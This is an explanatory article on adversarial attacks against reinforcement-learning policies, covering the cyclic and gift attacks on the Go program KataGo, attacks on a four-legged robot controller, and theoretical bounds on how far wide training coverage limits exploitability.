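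The adversary beats KataGo with what researchers call the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing the group inside it, but its network still predicts a win, and the adversary eventually captures the whole ring.

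By 2023, this adversary was winning 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72% at 10 million. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack only after they had defended KataGo against a simpler one. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed as well and won. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then allowed KataGo to pass only when passing couldn't change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained a second adversary against the patched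 program, and it learned the cyclic attack, which also works against the unpatched program.

In a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a likely reason for the weakness. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds at least two of them, the eye is usually false and won't protect the group. This rule fails for some groups that loop back on themselves, whose eyes look false but still keep the group alive. Such groups are very rare in self-play, so the network applies patterns from ordinary groups to them and gets the wrong answer. People can make this mistake too, but they usually learn the exception quickly once somebody explains it.

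### Practice positions in self-play

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions. In a 2023 online discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he reported that within two months the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions. He inferred that cyclic groups had previously been too rare for the network to learn a general method.

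The original adversary could no longer win until Wang and colleagues trained it further against KataGo's May 2023 network, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued the attack and won 65% against the December 2023 network. Wu added positions from their adversary to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another cyclic adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring, beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The 92% win rate that Tseng and colleagues give in their summary is presumably for a victim that searched less.

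They also found an attack that does not rely on a ring of stones. To encourage a different strategy, they started training from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group that the adversary had effectively lost survives. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

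KataGo had trained under the rule against repetition, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. But KataGo had not learned to use that input in this position.

### What did the attack cost?

Tseng and colleagues report that the fine-tuned cyclic adversary needed only 8% as much computation as the defence. They seem to have based this on training time measured in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day's work by a V100 graphics processor. Fine-tuning the original adversary took about 1,450 GPU-days, while KataGo had trained for about 18,400 since Wu added the first practice positions.

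However, most of those 18,400 GPU-days went into ordinary self-play, which KataGo would have needed anyway. If five games in a thousand began from practice positions and took as long as other games, they used about 90 GPU-days. By that estimate, the attack used about 16 times as much computation as the defence, not counting the work of writing the positions. The 8% figure is evidence that an attacker needs far less computation than it takes to build a strong Go program, but not that attacking takes less computation than patching.

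The practice positions were also still much rarer in training than in games against an attacker. If three self-play games in a thousand start with a cyclic group, an adversary that creates one in every game produces them over 300 times as often. KataGo might therefore do better if it met the attack in a much larger share of its training games.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While training KataGo, they had it play 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

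KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were weak players in every other respect.

The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, but with differences in details such as the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. To a person, these differences are subtle and hardly affect how hard the attack is to stop, but KataGo's defence didn't carry over reliably from one version of the attack to the next.

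The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat the KataGo from every round, even when KataGo used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that KataGo had been no more robust in those rounds. Someone who had stopped after round eight might have wrongly concluded that the defence was working.

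They also tested the final KataGo against an adversary from outside the nine rounds, again starting it from the early version of the original. This adversary never had access to the KataGos from rounds one to eight. It found another cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%, and further training didn't help.

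The defence may have made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final defended version, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

### A different kind of network

Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from KataGo's use of a convolutional network. Such a network computes its values at each point mainly from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. It could learn to judge a group's safety in a way that works locally but fails for large groups. A transformer can combine information from distant points within a single layer.

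For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. They then developed a new adversary from the original cyclic one, and it beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although it had never trained against a transformer and loses to amateurs.

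These results rule out convolution as the only cause, but a much deeper transformer might still do better, as Tseng and colleagues acknowledge. Their transformer trained for 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for the KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that combines the two designs. In 24 games provided by Wang and colleagues, the network lowered the probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. However, the test reused games from earlier attacks and did not train a new attacker against the network.

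### How much the defences helped

The table shows how often adversaries won at different amounts of search by the victim. A dash marks a setting that Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues don't list in their main results.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence, 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
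| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo with practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from outside the rounds | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

The undefended KataGo lost 72% of games even at 10 million visits. More search generally lowers the adversary's win rate, so the undefended KataGo would probably have lost between 72% and 97% of games at 65,536 visits. Both kinds of adversarially trained KataGo lost clearly less often at 65,536 visits.

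The rows for December 2023 and May 2024 show why results from a single attack can mislead. KataGo had more practice with cyclic positions by May, yet its measured loss rate at 65,536 visits was twice as high. The extra practice might have made KataGo worse, but more likely the second adversary was stronger. The December network's 27% loss rate is therefore only a lower bound on how often an attacker could beat it.

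Tseng and colleagues also test whether the victim makes mistakes that a person could have avoided, and all the defended programs do. Against a cyclic attack, an amateur would capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring, and would never offer the gift. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand. A program can therefore be superhuman in ordinary play and still fail this test because of one move that an amateur would have gotten right.

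### Could anyone collect enough attacks?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences generalised poorly and that the training lacked diversity. In self-play, KataGo always faces an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way. If its network misjudges rings, its opponent's does too, so neither is likely to create one or exploit the mistake.

The researchers still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against each fixed attack took little computation. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending in the nine-round experiment. They suggest developing faster ways to find varied attacks, or using methods such as PSRO that might discover the cyclic attack during training. They also suggest letting the program keep learning after deployment, so it is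 no longer a fixed target.

Wu is more doubtful about collecting examples. Even ordinary capturing races between two groups vary in the number of empty points around each group, the sizes of their eyes, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Each variation multiplies the number of cases, and a ring can occur in any of them. If ten features of a position could each take three values, nine rounds of training would have covered very few of the 59,049 combinations.

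Whether this matters depends on how far each example generalises. A person who understands why the ring is in danger can handle most of those combinations after seeing a few, and a network that could do the same would need only a modest collection of attacks. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo could still defend against the attacks it had trained on but kept losing to variations on them, which supports Wu's doubts. But the outside adversary's 4% win rate at 4,096 visits suggests that the defence covered more than the exact attacks in its training.

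### KataGo in 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that adding examples by hand had taught KataGo to correctly judge the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable across all such positions, and some combination of a large enough ring and other features will still defeat it.

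KataGo has also changed a lot since Tseng and colleagues attacked it. The project's training site lists more than 95 million training games, and the project announced a new, larger network there in April 2026. Later that year, it released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, found that these misread complicated fights less often, as it reports in *Transformers are here*. Neither announcement mentions a test against newly trained adversaries. The 56% from May 2024 therefore can't be applied to the current networks, and the switch to transformers is no reason to assume that they are safe.

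An online group of volunteers also collects positions that KataGo misjudges so that KataGo can train on them, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an interview for *Go Lives*. The interview was about a July 2026 match in which the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. In the second game, Shin played a long, complicated corner sequence that he had memorised. According to Morse, KataGo could not take into account that its opponent might already know the answers. The handicap was worth about 18 points, so the result isn't comparable to the cyclic attack, which works without one.

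### A walking robot on flat ground

Go programs train mostly against themselves, so their failures might be weak evidence about systems that train on deliberately varied conditions. Engineers of walking robots commonly use domain randomisation, which varies the physics, sensor noise and outside disturbances in simulation so that the policy can cope with real conditions. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a controller trained this way for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller was among the most robust available for walking robots, and a team had used it in a competition to explore underground tunnels and caves.

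The attacks in Go came from another agent's behaviour, whereas Shi and colleagues altered the robot's estimate of its own orientation and the speed commands it received. In simulation they also applied forces to its feet to imitate stumbling and slipping. They used experience with real robots to limit how large the changes could be and how quickly they could vary. For example, the commanded speed could be at most 0.5 metres per second in each direction.

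Shi and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO. It lost reward for every step the robot stayed up and gained some for making it tilt, shake or strain its joints. Without further constraints, attackers tended to switch abruptly between the largest positive and negative errors, which real sensors rarely do. Penalising large weights in the attacker's network made its output smoother. The resulting sequences of small errors could topple the robot on flat ground, and attacks without the foot forces also worked on the real robot.

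The controller has more than 300 inputs, and an attack is a sequence of changes to them. Random errors tend to cancel out, as the random walker's steps do in the box task, but an attacker can time each error to add to the previous one.

Shi and colleagues also ran a small attack-and-defence experiment with a simpler controller. A simulated robot walked forward at 0.4 metres per second while the attacker pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. At first the attacker could push sideways in only one direction, and it learned to knock the robot over. The researchers trained the controller further with these pushes. They then let a new attacker push from both sides, and it knocked the robot over again, mostly with pushes from the side that the first attacker couldn't use.

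The experiment shows that practice with pushes from one side didn't teach the robot to handle pushes from the other, even though a person would consider them mirror images. It doesn't show whether the patched controller would have withstood a new attack with the original limits, because the second attacker had more options than the first. It also doesn't show that the patch created the weakness on the other side, which may have been there from the start.

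Shi and colleagues report that training with the discovered attacks can make a controller notably more robust. They replaced only part of the randomised training with attacks, because too many made the robot overcautious. Their results support keeping randomised training and using attacks to find the weaknesses it leaves.

Similar methods can search for dangerous behaviour by other agents. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Koren and colleagues, who looked for ways a pedestrian could walk that would make a self-driving car hit them.

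### Searching for bad situations

Training an adversary takes a lot of compute and usually yields one way to win. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses less compute to find weaknesses in policies that act among other agents, such as one that controls a football team. MADRID searches directly for situations that the policy handles badly instead of training an opponent.

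It uses quality-diversity search, which groups solutions by chosen features, keeps the best one found in each group, and creates new candidates by altering the stored ones. In football, for example, one could group situations by where the ball is and keep the most damaging situation found for each part of the pitch. The search can then return weaknesses from all over the pitch, whereas training gives an adversary little incentive to find a second winning trick once it has one.

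The thesis contrasts MADRID with the attacks on Go programs by Wang and colleagues and by Timbers and colleagues, which both rely on reinforcement learning and computationally intensive tree search. MADRID works with any kind of policy and needs neither training nor access to gradients, which show how changing a network's weights would change its output.

A football policy's poor defending with three of its players in one corner matters only if an opponent can bring about that position in a match. A trained adversary has to reach any weakness it exploits from the normal start of the game, so its wins show that the weakness is reachable. MADRID's findings are more like the practice positions that Wu added to KataGo's training, and might be most useful in the same way, as starting points for more training.

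### An attacker that explores

An adversary can also miss a weakness because it explores too little. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, point out that earlier attackers mostly explored by adding random noise to their actions. Their method, IMAP, gives the attacker a bonus for exploring more systematically. If J(π, σ) is the victim's expected success, the attacker maximises

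−J(π, σ) + τ · B(d)

where d is the visitation distribution that the attack produces, B is the bonus and τ sets its weight. One version of B rewards the attacker for visiting states as evenly as possible, much like the entropy bonus that Ashlag and colleagues gave to policies they wanted to make robust. Others reward it for going where its earlier policies didn't, for behaving differently from those policies, or for luring the victim towards particular states.

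In a game with an opponent, the bonus can be based on the attacker's states, the victim's, or both. The choice matters because an attacker could move in many ways without affecting the victim. Exploration can also keep the attacker from exploiting a weakness it has found, so IMAP adjusts τ during training to stop the bonus from interfering with winning.

Zheng and colleagues tested IMAP with both kinds of attack. In You Shall Not Pass, IMAP controlled the blocker and could affect the runner only through the blocker's movements. It won 84% of games, more than Gleave and colleagues' method won in the same experiments, although that method had won 86% in their own 2019 paper. The percentages from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

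The two blockers also won in different ways. The one trained with the older method collapsed on the ground, as in 2019, while IMAP's learned to intercept the runner and make it fall. This behaviour came from the bonus for going where earlier policies hadn't. Because a good blocker should intercept the runner, some of IMAP's success may come from playing the game better. One could check this with the test Wang and colleagues used in Go, by seeing whether the new blocker also beats runners that ordinary blockers struggle against.

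In the other tests, which had no opponent, IMAP made small changes to a simulated robot's observations. Zheng and colleagues attacked robots that had trained with WocaR, a leading defence against such changes, and lowered their performance by 34% to 54% across four tasks. One two-legged robot had learned to keep its body low, which protected it from an earlier attack, but IMAP found states in which the robot leaned too far forward and fell.

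Some defences withstood an attacker with one kind of bonus but failed against an attacker with a different kind. Tseng and colleagues saw something similar in Go, where they found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the adversary. A defence that survives several attackers may therefore still be weak if they all explored in the same way, and an engineer may learn less from more random seeds than from a different kind of attacker.

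## Why can a policy trained on wide coverage still be exploited?

The defended Go programs and the walking robot trained under deliberately varied conditions both lost to attackers that searched for their weaknesses. A bound from reinforcement learning theory helps explain why. It limits how much a policy can lose, based on the mistakes the policy makes in its training states and the largest density ratio an opponent can cause, which is how many times more often a state comes up against that opponent than in training. Varied training can lower this ratio, but the ratio may still be enormous, and training may never reveal the mistakes an opponent can exploit.

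### What coverage guarantees

Take a zero-sum game with discount factor γ, and let V*(s) be the return the victim can expect from state s onwards if both sides play optimally. Suppose the victim follows its policy π for one step, the opponent picks action b, and both play optimally after that. The victim can then expect

q(s, b) = Σ_a π(a | s) · [r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V*(s′)]

The victim's loss in state s is the gap between V*(s) and the worst of these returns:

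l(s) = V*(s) − min_b q(s, b)

A player who always picks rock gets −1 against the worst reply, and V* is 0, so the loss l is 1. The loss is never negative, because no way of choosing an action can guarantee more than V*(s).

To get from these one-step losses to exploitability, we start by splitting the total loss against an opponent σ into the losses at each step:

V − J(π, σ) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_σ(s) · [V*(s) − Σ_b σ(b | s) · q(s, b)]

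Here d_σ is the visitation distribution when π plays against σ, with later steps counting for less. Similarly, when chess players review a game with a computer, the total drop in the computer's evaluation is the sum of the drops at each move. The one-agent version is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses it throughout its analysis. With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so losing 0.01 at every step adds up to a loss of 1.

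Next, we assume that the opponent always picks the worst action for the victim. This can only make the term in brackets larger, and that term becomes l(s).

We still don't know d_σ, because it depends on the attack. But d_σ(s) is at most C · d_train(s), where C is the concentrability coefficient, the largest density ratio that any opponent can cause. Since l is never negative,

exploitability(π) ≤ C/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_train(s) · l(s)

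The sum is the victim's average loss over its training states. The argument works for any opponent, so it covers the best response too.

Agarwal and colleagues use the same density-ratio step for a single agent. They explain that results in machine learning theory usually bound a model's average error on data like its training data, not its error on the worst possible input. The density ratio links these two errors. In *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2021) use similar ratios for two players and note that these ratios stay finite if the training states are diverse enough.

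The guarantee gets weaker if the learner also has to estimate V*. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved that an error of ε in the estimated values can reduce the policy's performance by up to 2γε/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.99, this bound is almost 20,000 times ε.

### One bad state in a million

Suppose a policy plays perfectly except in one state, where it loses 1 point on every visit. In training, the game is in that state one step in a million. The average loss is then 0.000001 points per step, which lowers the discounted return by only 0.0001, far too little to notice in ordinary tests. If we treat the steps as independent, a training run of 800,000 steps, like Lim and Soh's, has a 45% chance of never visiting the state.

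An attacker now finds a way to hold the game in that state one step in ten. The density ratio is 0.1/0.000001, or 100,000, and the victim's discounted loss is 0.1 · 1 · 100 = 10. The bound gives the same figure:

100,000/(1 − 0.99) · 0.000001 = 10

C, γ and the average loss alone can't give a tighter limit, because the victim in this game loses that much. If C were 10, the victim could lose at most 0.001 for the same average loss.

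The bound is exact here only because the attacker gives up nothing to reach the bad state. Real attackers may have to make poor moves to get there, as the Go adversaries seem to, since they lose to most amateurs. Those moves help the victim, so its total loss is smaller than the bound.

### Familiar states, unseen actions

Training data can include every state but leave out the opponent's most damaging action in some of them. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) gives an example with only one state. Each player picks one of two actions, and the table shows the row player's gain, which equals the column player's loss.

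| Row player's action | Column player picks b₁ | Column player picks b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The two games differ only in the outcome when the row player plays a₂ and the column player plays b₁. The row player should always pick a₁ in game 1 and a₂ in game 2. But if the data contain only the other three pairs of actions, the records from the two games look the same, however many there are.

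We calculate that the row player's best compromise is to toss a coin, which leaves an exploitability of 0.125 in each game. Cui and Du add the two players' losses and prove that no algorithm can guarantee a total below 0.25.

There is only one state here, so the density ratio for states is 1, the lowest it can be. The bound still holds, but nobody can work out l from the data.

Data that cover the best policy can be enough for a single agent to learn from. Cui and Du prove that in a two-player game, the data must also show what happens when either player deviates from optimal play while the other sticks to it, a condition they call unilateral concentration. The data don't have to show both players deviating at once, so if each player has 100 actions and one of them is best, the data need to include only 199 of the 10,000 possible pairs. Under this condition, their algorithm's error shrinks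 in proportion to 1/√n with n samples. They show that the condition is necessary in turn-based games too.

An engineer usually doesn't know the optimal strategies, so they can't tell which 199 pairs to collect. Self-play between two strong, similar players may produce mostly games in which neither deviates much, and Cui and Du prove that covering only optimal play is not enough.

How often the opponent takes each action matters, even if it sometimes takes the worst one. A random walker with six equally likely actions takes any given action on a sixth of its visits to a state, so the state-action density ratio is at most six times the state density ratio. If a self-play opponent takes an action on only one visit in 10,000, the state-action ratio can be 10,000 times the state ratio.

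### Training for the average opponent

A policy can also train against every kind of opponent and still be exploitable, because training usually maximises its average return. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player trains equally often against three opponents, one who always picks rock, one who always picks paper and one who always picks scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average, so "always rock" is a best response to the mix, even though it loses every game to the opponent who always picks paper.

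A slightly uneven mix makes this worse. If 34% of the opponents pick scissors, 33% pick rock and 33% pick paper, "always rock" is the only best response, with an average gain of 0.01 per game. A learner that finds this best response will have a strategy with an exploitability of 1.

The policy can be exploited even though the opponents' three actions are about equally common in training, because training reduced the average loss against the training opponents, while the bound uses l, the loss against the worst opponent. With the even mix, "always rock" has an average loss of 0 but an l of 1.

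*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a similar example using regret matching, a learning rule that favours actions that would have done better in past rounds. Against a fixed opponent, the learner switches to paper in the second round, and after 1,000 rounds its average strategy is to play paper 99.93% of the time. Paper is the best response to that opponent, but a player who switched to scissors would beat this average strategy almost every time.

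The result is different if the opponent keeps learning too. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every game so far. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) uses a result from Freund and Schapire's work in 1999. After T games,

exploitability of the average strategies ≤ (regret of player 1 + regret of player 2) / T

If each player's regret is 0.01 per game, the exploitability is at most 0.02. This guarantee applies to the average of the strategies a player used during training, not to the last one. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that when both players learn by gradient steps of equal size, their strategies can circle the equilibrium without getting closer, even in games with a single state. An engineer who deploys only the final network might therefore deploy an exploitable strategy.

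### How low can the density ratio go?

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, study the lowest C that any training data could achieve, which they call coverability. Applied to opponents, their formula for it is

lowest possible C = Σ_s max_σ d_σ(s)

For each state, we take the largest share of time that any opponent can make the game spend there, and add up these shares. The best training data contain each state in proportion to its largest share. If no opponent can affect which states come up, the shares add up to 1. If an attacker can hold the game in whichever of S states it chooses, each of those shares is close to 1, so they add up to about S, and C is at least about S however varied the training is.

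The number of states grows exponentially with the number of inputs the attacker controls. The table divides each input into ten bins and assumes that an attacker can hold the inputs in any combination of bins. The last column gives the average training loss at which the bound guarantees a worst-case loss of at most 1, for γ = 0.99.

| Inputs the attacker controls | Cells, and lowest possible C | Average loss required |
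|---|---|---|
| 2, like the person's position in the box task | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 15, like the joint positions of an ant | 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 24, like the joint positions of a humanoid | 10²⁴ | 10⁻²⁶ |

Nobody could confirm that a policy meets the requirement in the last row. Suppose a tester could observe l directly, no mistake has a loss above 1, and the tester finds no mistakes in n independent samples. The average loss is then probably below about 3/n. Confirming the figure for two inputs would take about 30,000 samples, and confirming the figure for 24 inputs would take 3 × 10²⁶.

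The table is pessimistic because it treats every cell as a separate problem. Xie and colleagues point out that a video game can show a vast number of images even if its program has only a few underlying states, and that coverability then depends only on those states. If a blocker's 10²⁴ poses amount to a few situations for the runner, such as whether the way is clear, C for those situations could be small. But the runner's network would have to respond the same way to every pose within a situation, and the runner that fell over when its opponent writhed on the ground didn't do this.

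Wide coverage isn't strictly necessary either. A policy that has learned a correct general rule makes no mistakes in any state, so l is always 0 and the bound is 0 for any finite C.

### A low density ratio can still require too much data

A learner also has to find a good policy from the data it has. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can be impractical with a fixed set of recordings, even if coverage is good.

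They construct a family of one-agent tasks with up to S states, two actions and a C of at most 16. The learner is told in advance that one of only two candidate value functions, which give the expected return for each state and action, is correct. Yet every algorithm that uses fewer than about S^(1/3) samples does badly on at least one of the tasks. With 10²⁴ states, that is about 100 million samples, ignoring a constant factor.

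The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, where the data include states that no policy can reach in the task. These states create misleading correlations with reachable ones, so more varied data could make learning harder if the extra states never occur in real play.

A similar result holds for data collected by real policies, which rules out unreachable states. The number of samples must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with C or 1/(1 − γ).

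Many existing methods avoid these problems by assuming that the network satisfies completeness. This means that for any value function the network can represent, it can also represent the values that function implies one step earlier. Completeness is hard to ensure, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that a more flexible network may violate it more severely.

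Foster and colleagues' result matters less for learners that have a simulator. They note that known methods succeed under the same conditions if the learner can start new episodes from states in the data. Xie and colleagues prove that when coverability is low and completeness holds, a learner can explore efficiently without being given good data. The box-carrying robots and the Go programs could generate new experience in this way, but a driving policy trained only on recorded traffic could not.

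### Retraining changes which states come up

Both C and l depend on the victim as well as the opponent. Suppose a runner falls within the first few steps of most games, so it gets little practice near the finish line. Retraining might fix the early falls, but the runner would then spend more time near the finish line, where it may make other mistakes.

An update may improve a policy's actions in the states the old policy visited but still lower its return if the new policy spends more time in states where it hasn't trained. *Muesli* (2021), which introduces a reinforcement learning algorithm, explains this risk with the performance difference lemma.

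An attacker can also switch to an existing weakness that retraining didn't fix. Suppose a policy has two bad states, each adding 1 to the loss per visit, and an attacker can force the game into either one, but not both, on one step in ten. If retraining fixes one state and halves the average training loss, the worst-case loss is still 10 per 100 steps, because the attacker can use the other state.

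Czempin and Gleave suspect that retraining against a single adversary may only move the victim to a new local equilibrium. Training stalls there because small changes to the policy no longer help against that adversary. The victim may still lose to an adversary it hasn't trained against. The bound applies only to the current policy, so engineers have to reassess C and l after every round of retraining.

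### When coverage is enough

The box task avoids most of these difficulties. The person can't obstruct anything, so an optimal robot does equally well whatever they do, and the data don't need to include a particular worst action. The same response is right wherever the person stands, so the robot never has to do worse against one walker to do better against another. The person's two coordinates are also fairly easy to cover.

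The bound also becomes simpler in this case. Since the person's choice of action doesn't change the loss in a state, the robot's total loss in training is exactly the average of l divided by 1 − γ. Therefore

exploitability ≤ C · (optimal return − return in training)

Suppose training beside a wide-ranging walker keeps C as low as 10, and the robot comes within 0.05 points of the optimal return. No walker could then lower its return by more than 0.5 points. If C were 100,000, the limit would be 5,000 points, which is useless in a task with a maximum score of about 6.

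This fits the finding that robots trained beside the natural walk stayed robust, but nobody has measured C for those robots. C could be large if we count every exact position separately, and would be small only if the network treats nearby positions alike. C also depends on whether the robot freezes, because a frozen robot can spend far longer in one joint state than it did in training.

Most other tasks, including highway driving, the hidden-recipe kitchens and Go, lack at least one of these features.

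### Should training concentrate on high-loss states?

Spreading the training data evenly is a way to lower C. An engineer could instead find the states where l is high and train the policy on them more often. If the one bad state in a million came up in a tenth of training steps, training would strongly push the policy towards correcting its mistake there.

Song (2024) makes the case for this approach in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*. As an agent improves, it meets the situations it handles badly less often, so random variation provides little practice where the agent needs it most. Song adds that the last 10% of situations are often much harder to learn than the first 90%.

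Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, compared this approach with a more even spread in three board games. AlphaZero is a self-play algorithm that, like KataGo, combines a neural network with search. They gave each position a regret score, which differs from the regret in Freund and Schapire's result:

regret(s) = average of (evaluation − final result)² over the moves from s to the end of the game

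A second network learned to predict which positions have high regret, including positions that the program considered in its search but never played. The program stored those with the highest regret and started about half of its later games from them. It chose a stored position about 1,000 times as often as one with half the regret.

In Othello, Hex and small versions of Go, this method beat ordinary AlphaZero by an average of 77 Elo points, and beat a method that chose evenly among stored positions by 89 points. The researchers then continued training an already strong Go program. Its win rate against KataGo on a 9-by-9 board rose from 69.3% to 78.2% with this method, but stayed around 69% with evenly chosen positions and 70% with ordinary training. Tsai and colleagues think choosing evenly stops being useful late in training because the program has already mastered most positions.

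These results are good evidence that concentrating on mistakes makes a program stronger, but Tsai and colleagues didn't report training a new attacker against it. Their regret score could also miss the weaknesses an attacker would use. If both sides in self-play wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, and neither attacks it, the game's result may match the program's evaluation. The position then has low regret even though l is high.

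Other methods train only on the worst fraction τ of episodes. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains a planner for self-driving cars, shows that a rare failure can then count for up to 1/τ times as much as in an ordinary average. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that maximising the return over the worst episodes is the same as preparing for a worst-case change in how often each episode occurs, where no episode can become more than 1/τ times as common. To prepare for an episode becoming 100,000 times as common, the policy would have to learn from only one episode in 100,000, so nearly all the data would go unused.

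A policy also can't learn from the worst episodes until they are in the data. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, a 2026 paper on defending computer networks, agents that gave extra weight to their worst episodes failed catastrophically in 9% of episodes, compared with 1.5% for a standard method. The paper attributes this to the agents not yet having collected enough varied episodes for the extra weight to help.

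Another option is to reuse ordinary episodes to estimate what would happen under attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, do this for attacks that slightly alter what a policy observes. Each episode's weight is a product over its steps:

weight = Π_t (probability of the action under attack / its probability in training)

An episode of 100 steps gets a weight of about 14,000 if the attack makes every action 10% more likely, and about 0.00003 if it makes every action 10% less likely. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate when the attack differs a lot from training. To limit this, Andam and colleagues gradually strengthened the attack and used short stretches of each episode.

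Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 trained attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier work, and their method had the best worst-case performance. This is better evidence of robustness than a higher win rate in ordinary games. But the attacks could only make small changes to observations, while an opponent can lead its victim into a completely different part of the game. They also found that the attacker settings that did the most damage to one policy often worked badly against another, so a test with only a few settings can make a policy look more robust than it is.

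Giving extra weight to high-loss states is therefore most useful after someone has found them, and finding them took the most resources in the nine rounds in Go. Until then, spreading training evenly across states is a reasonable precaution, because it keeps any state from being extremely rare in training.
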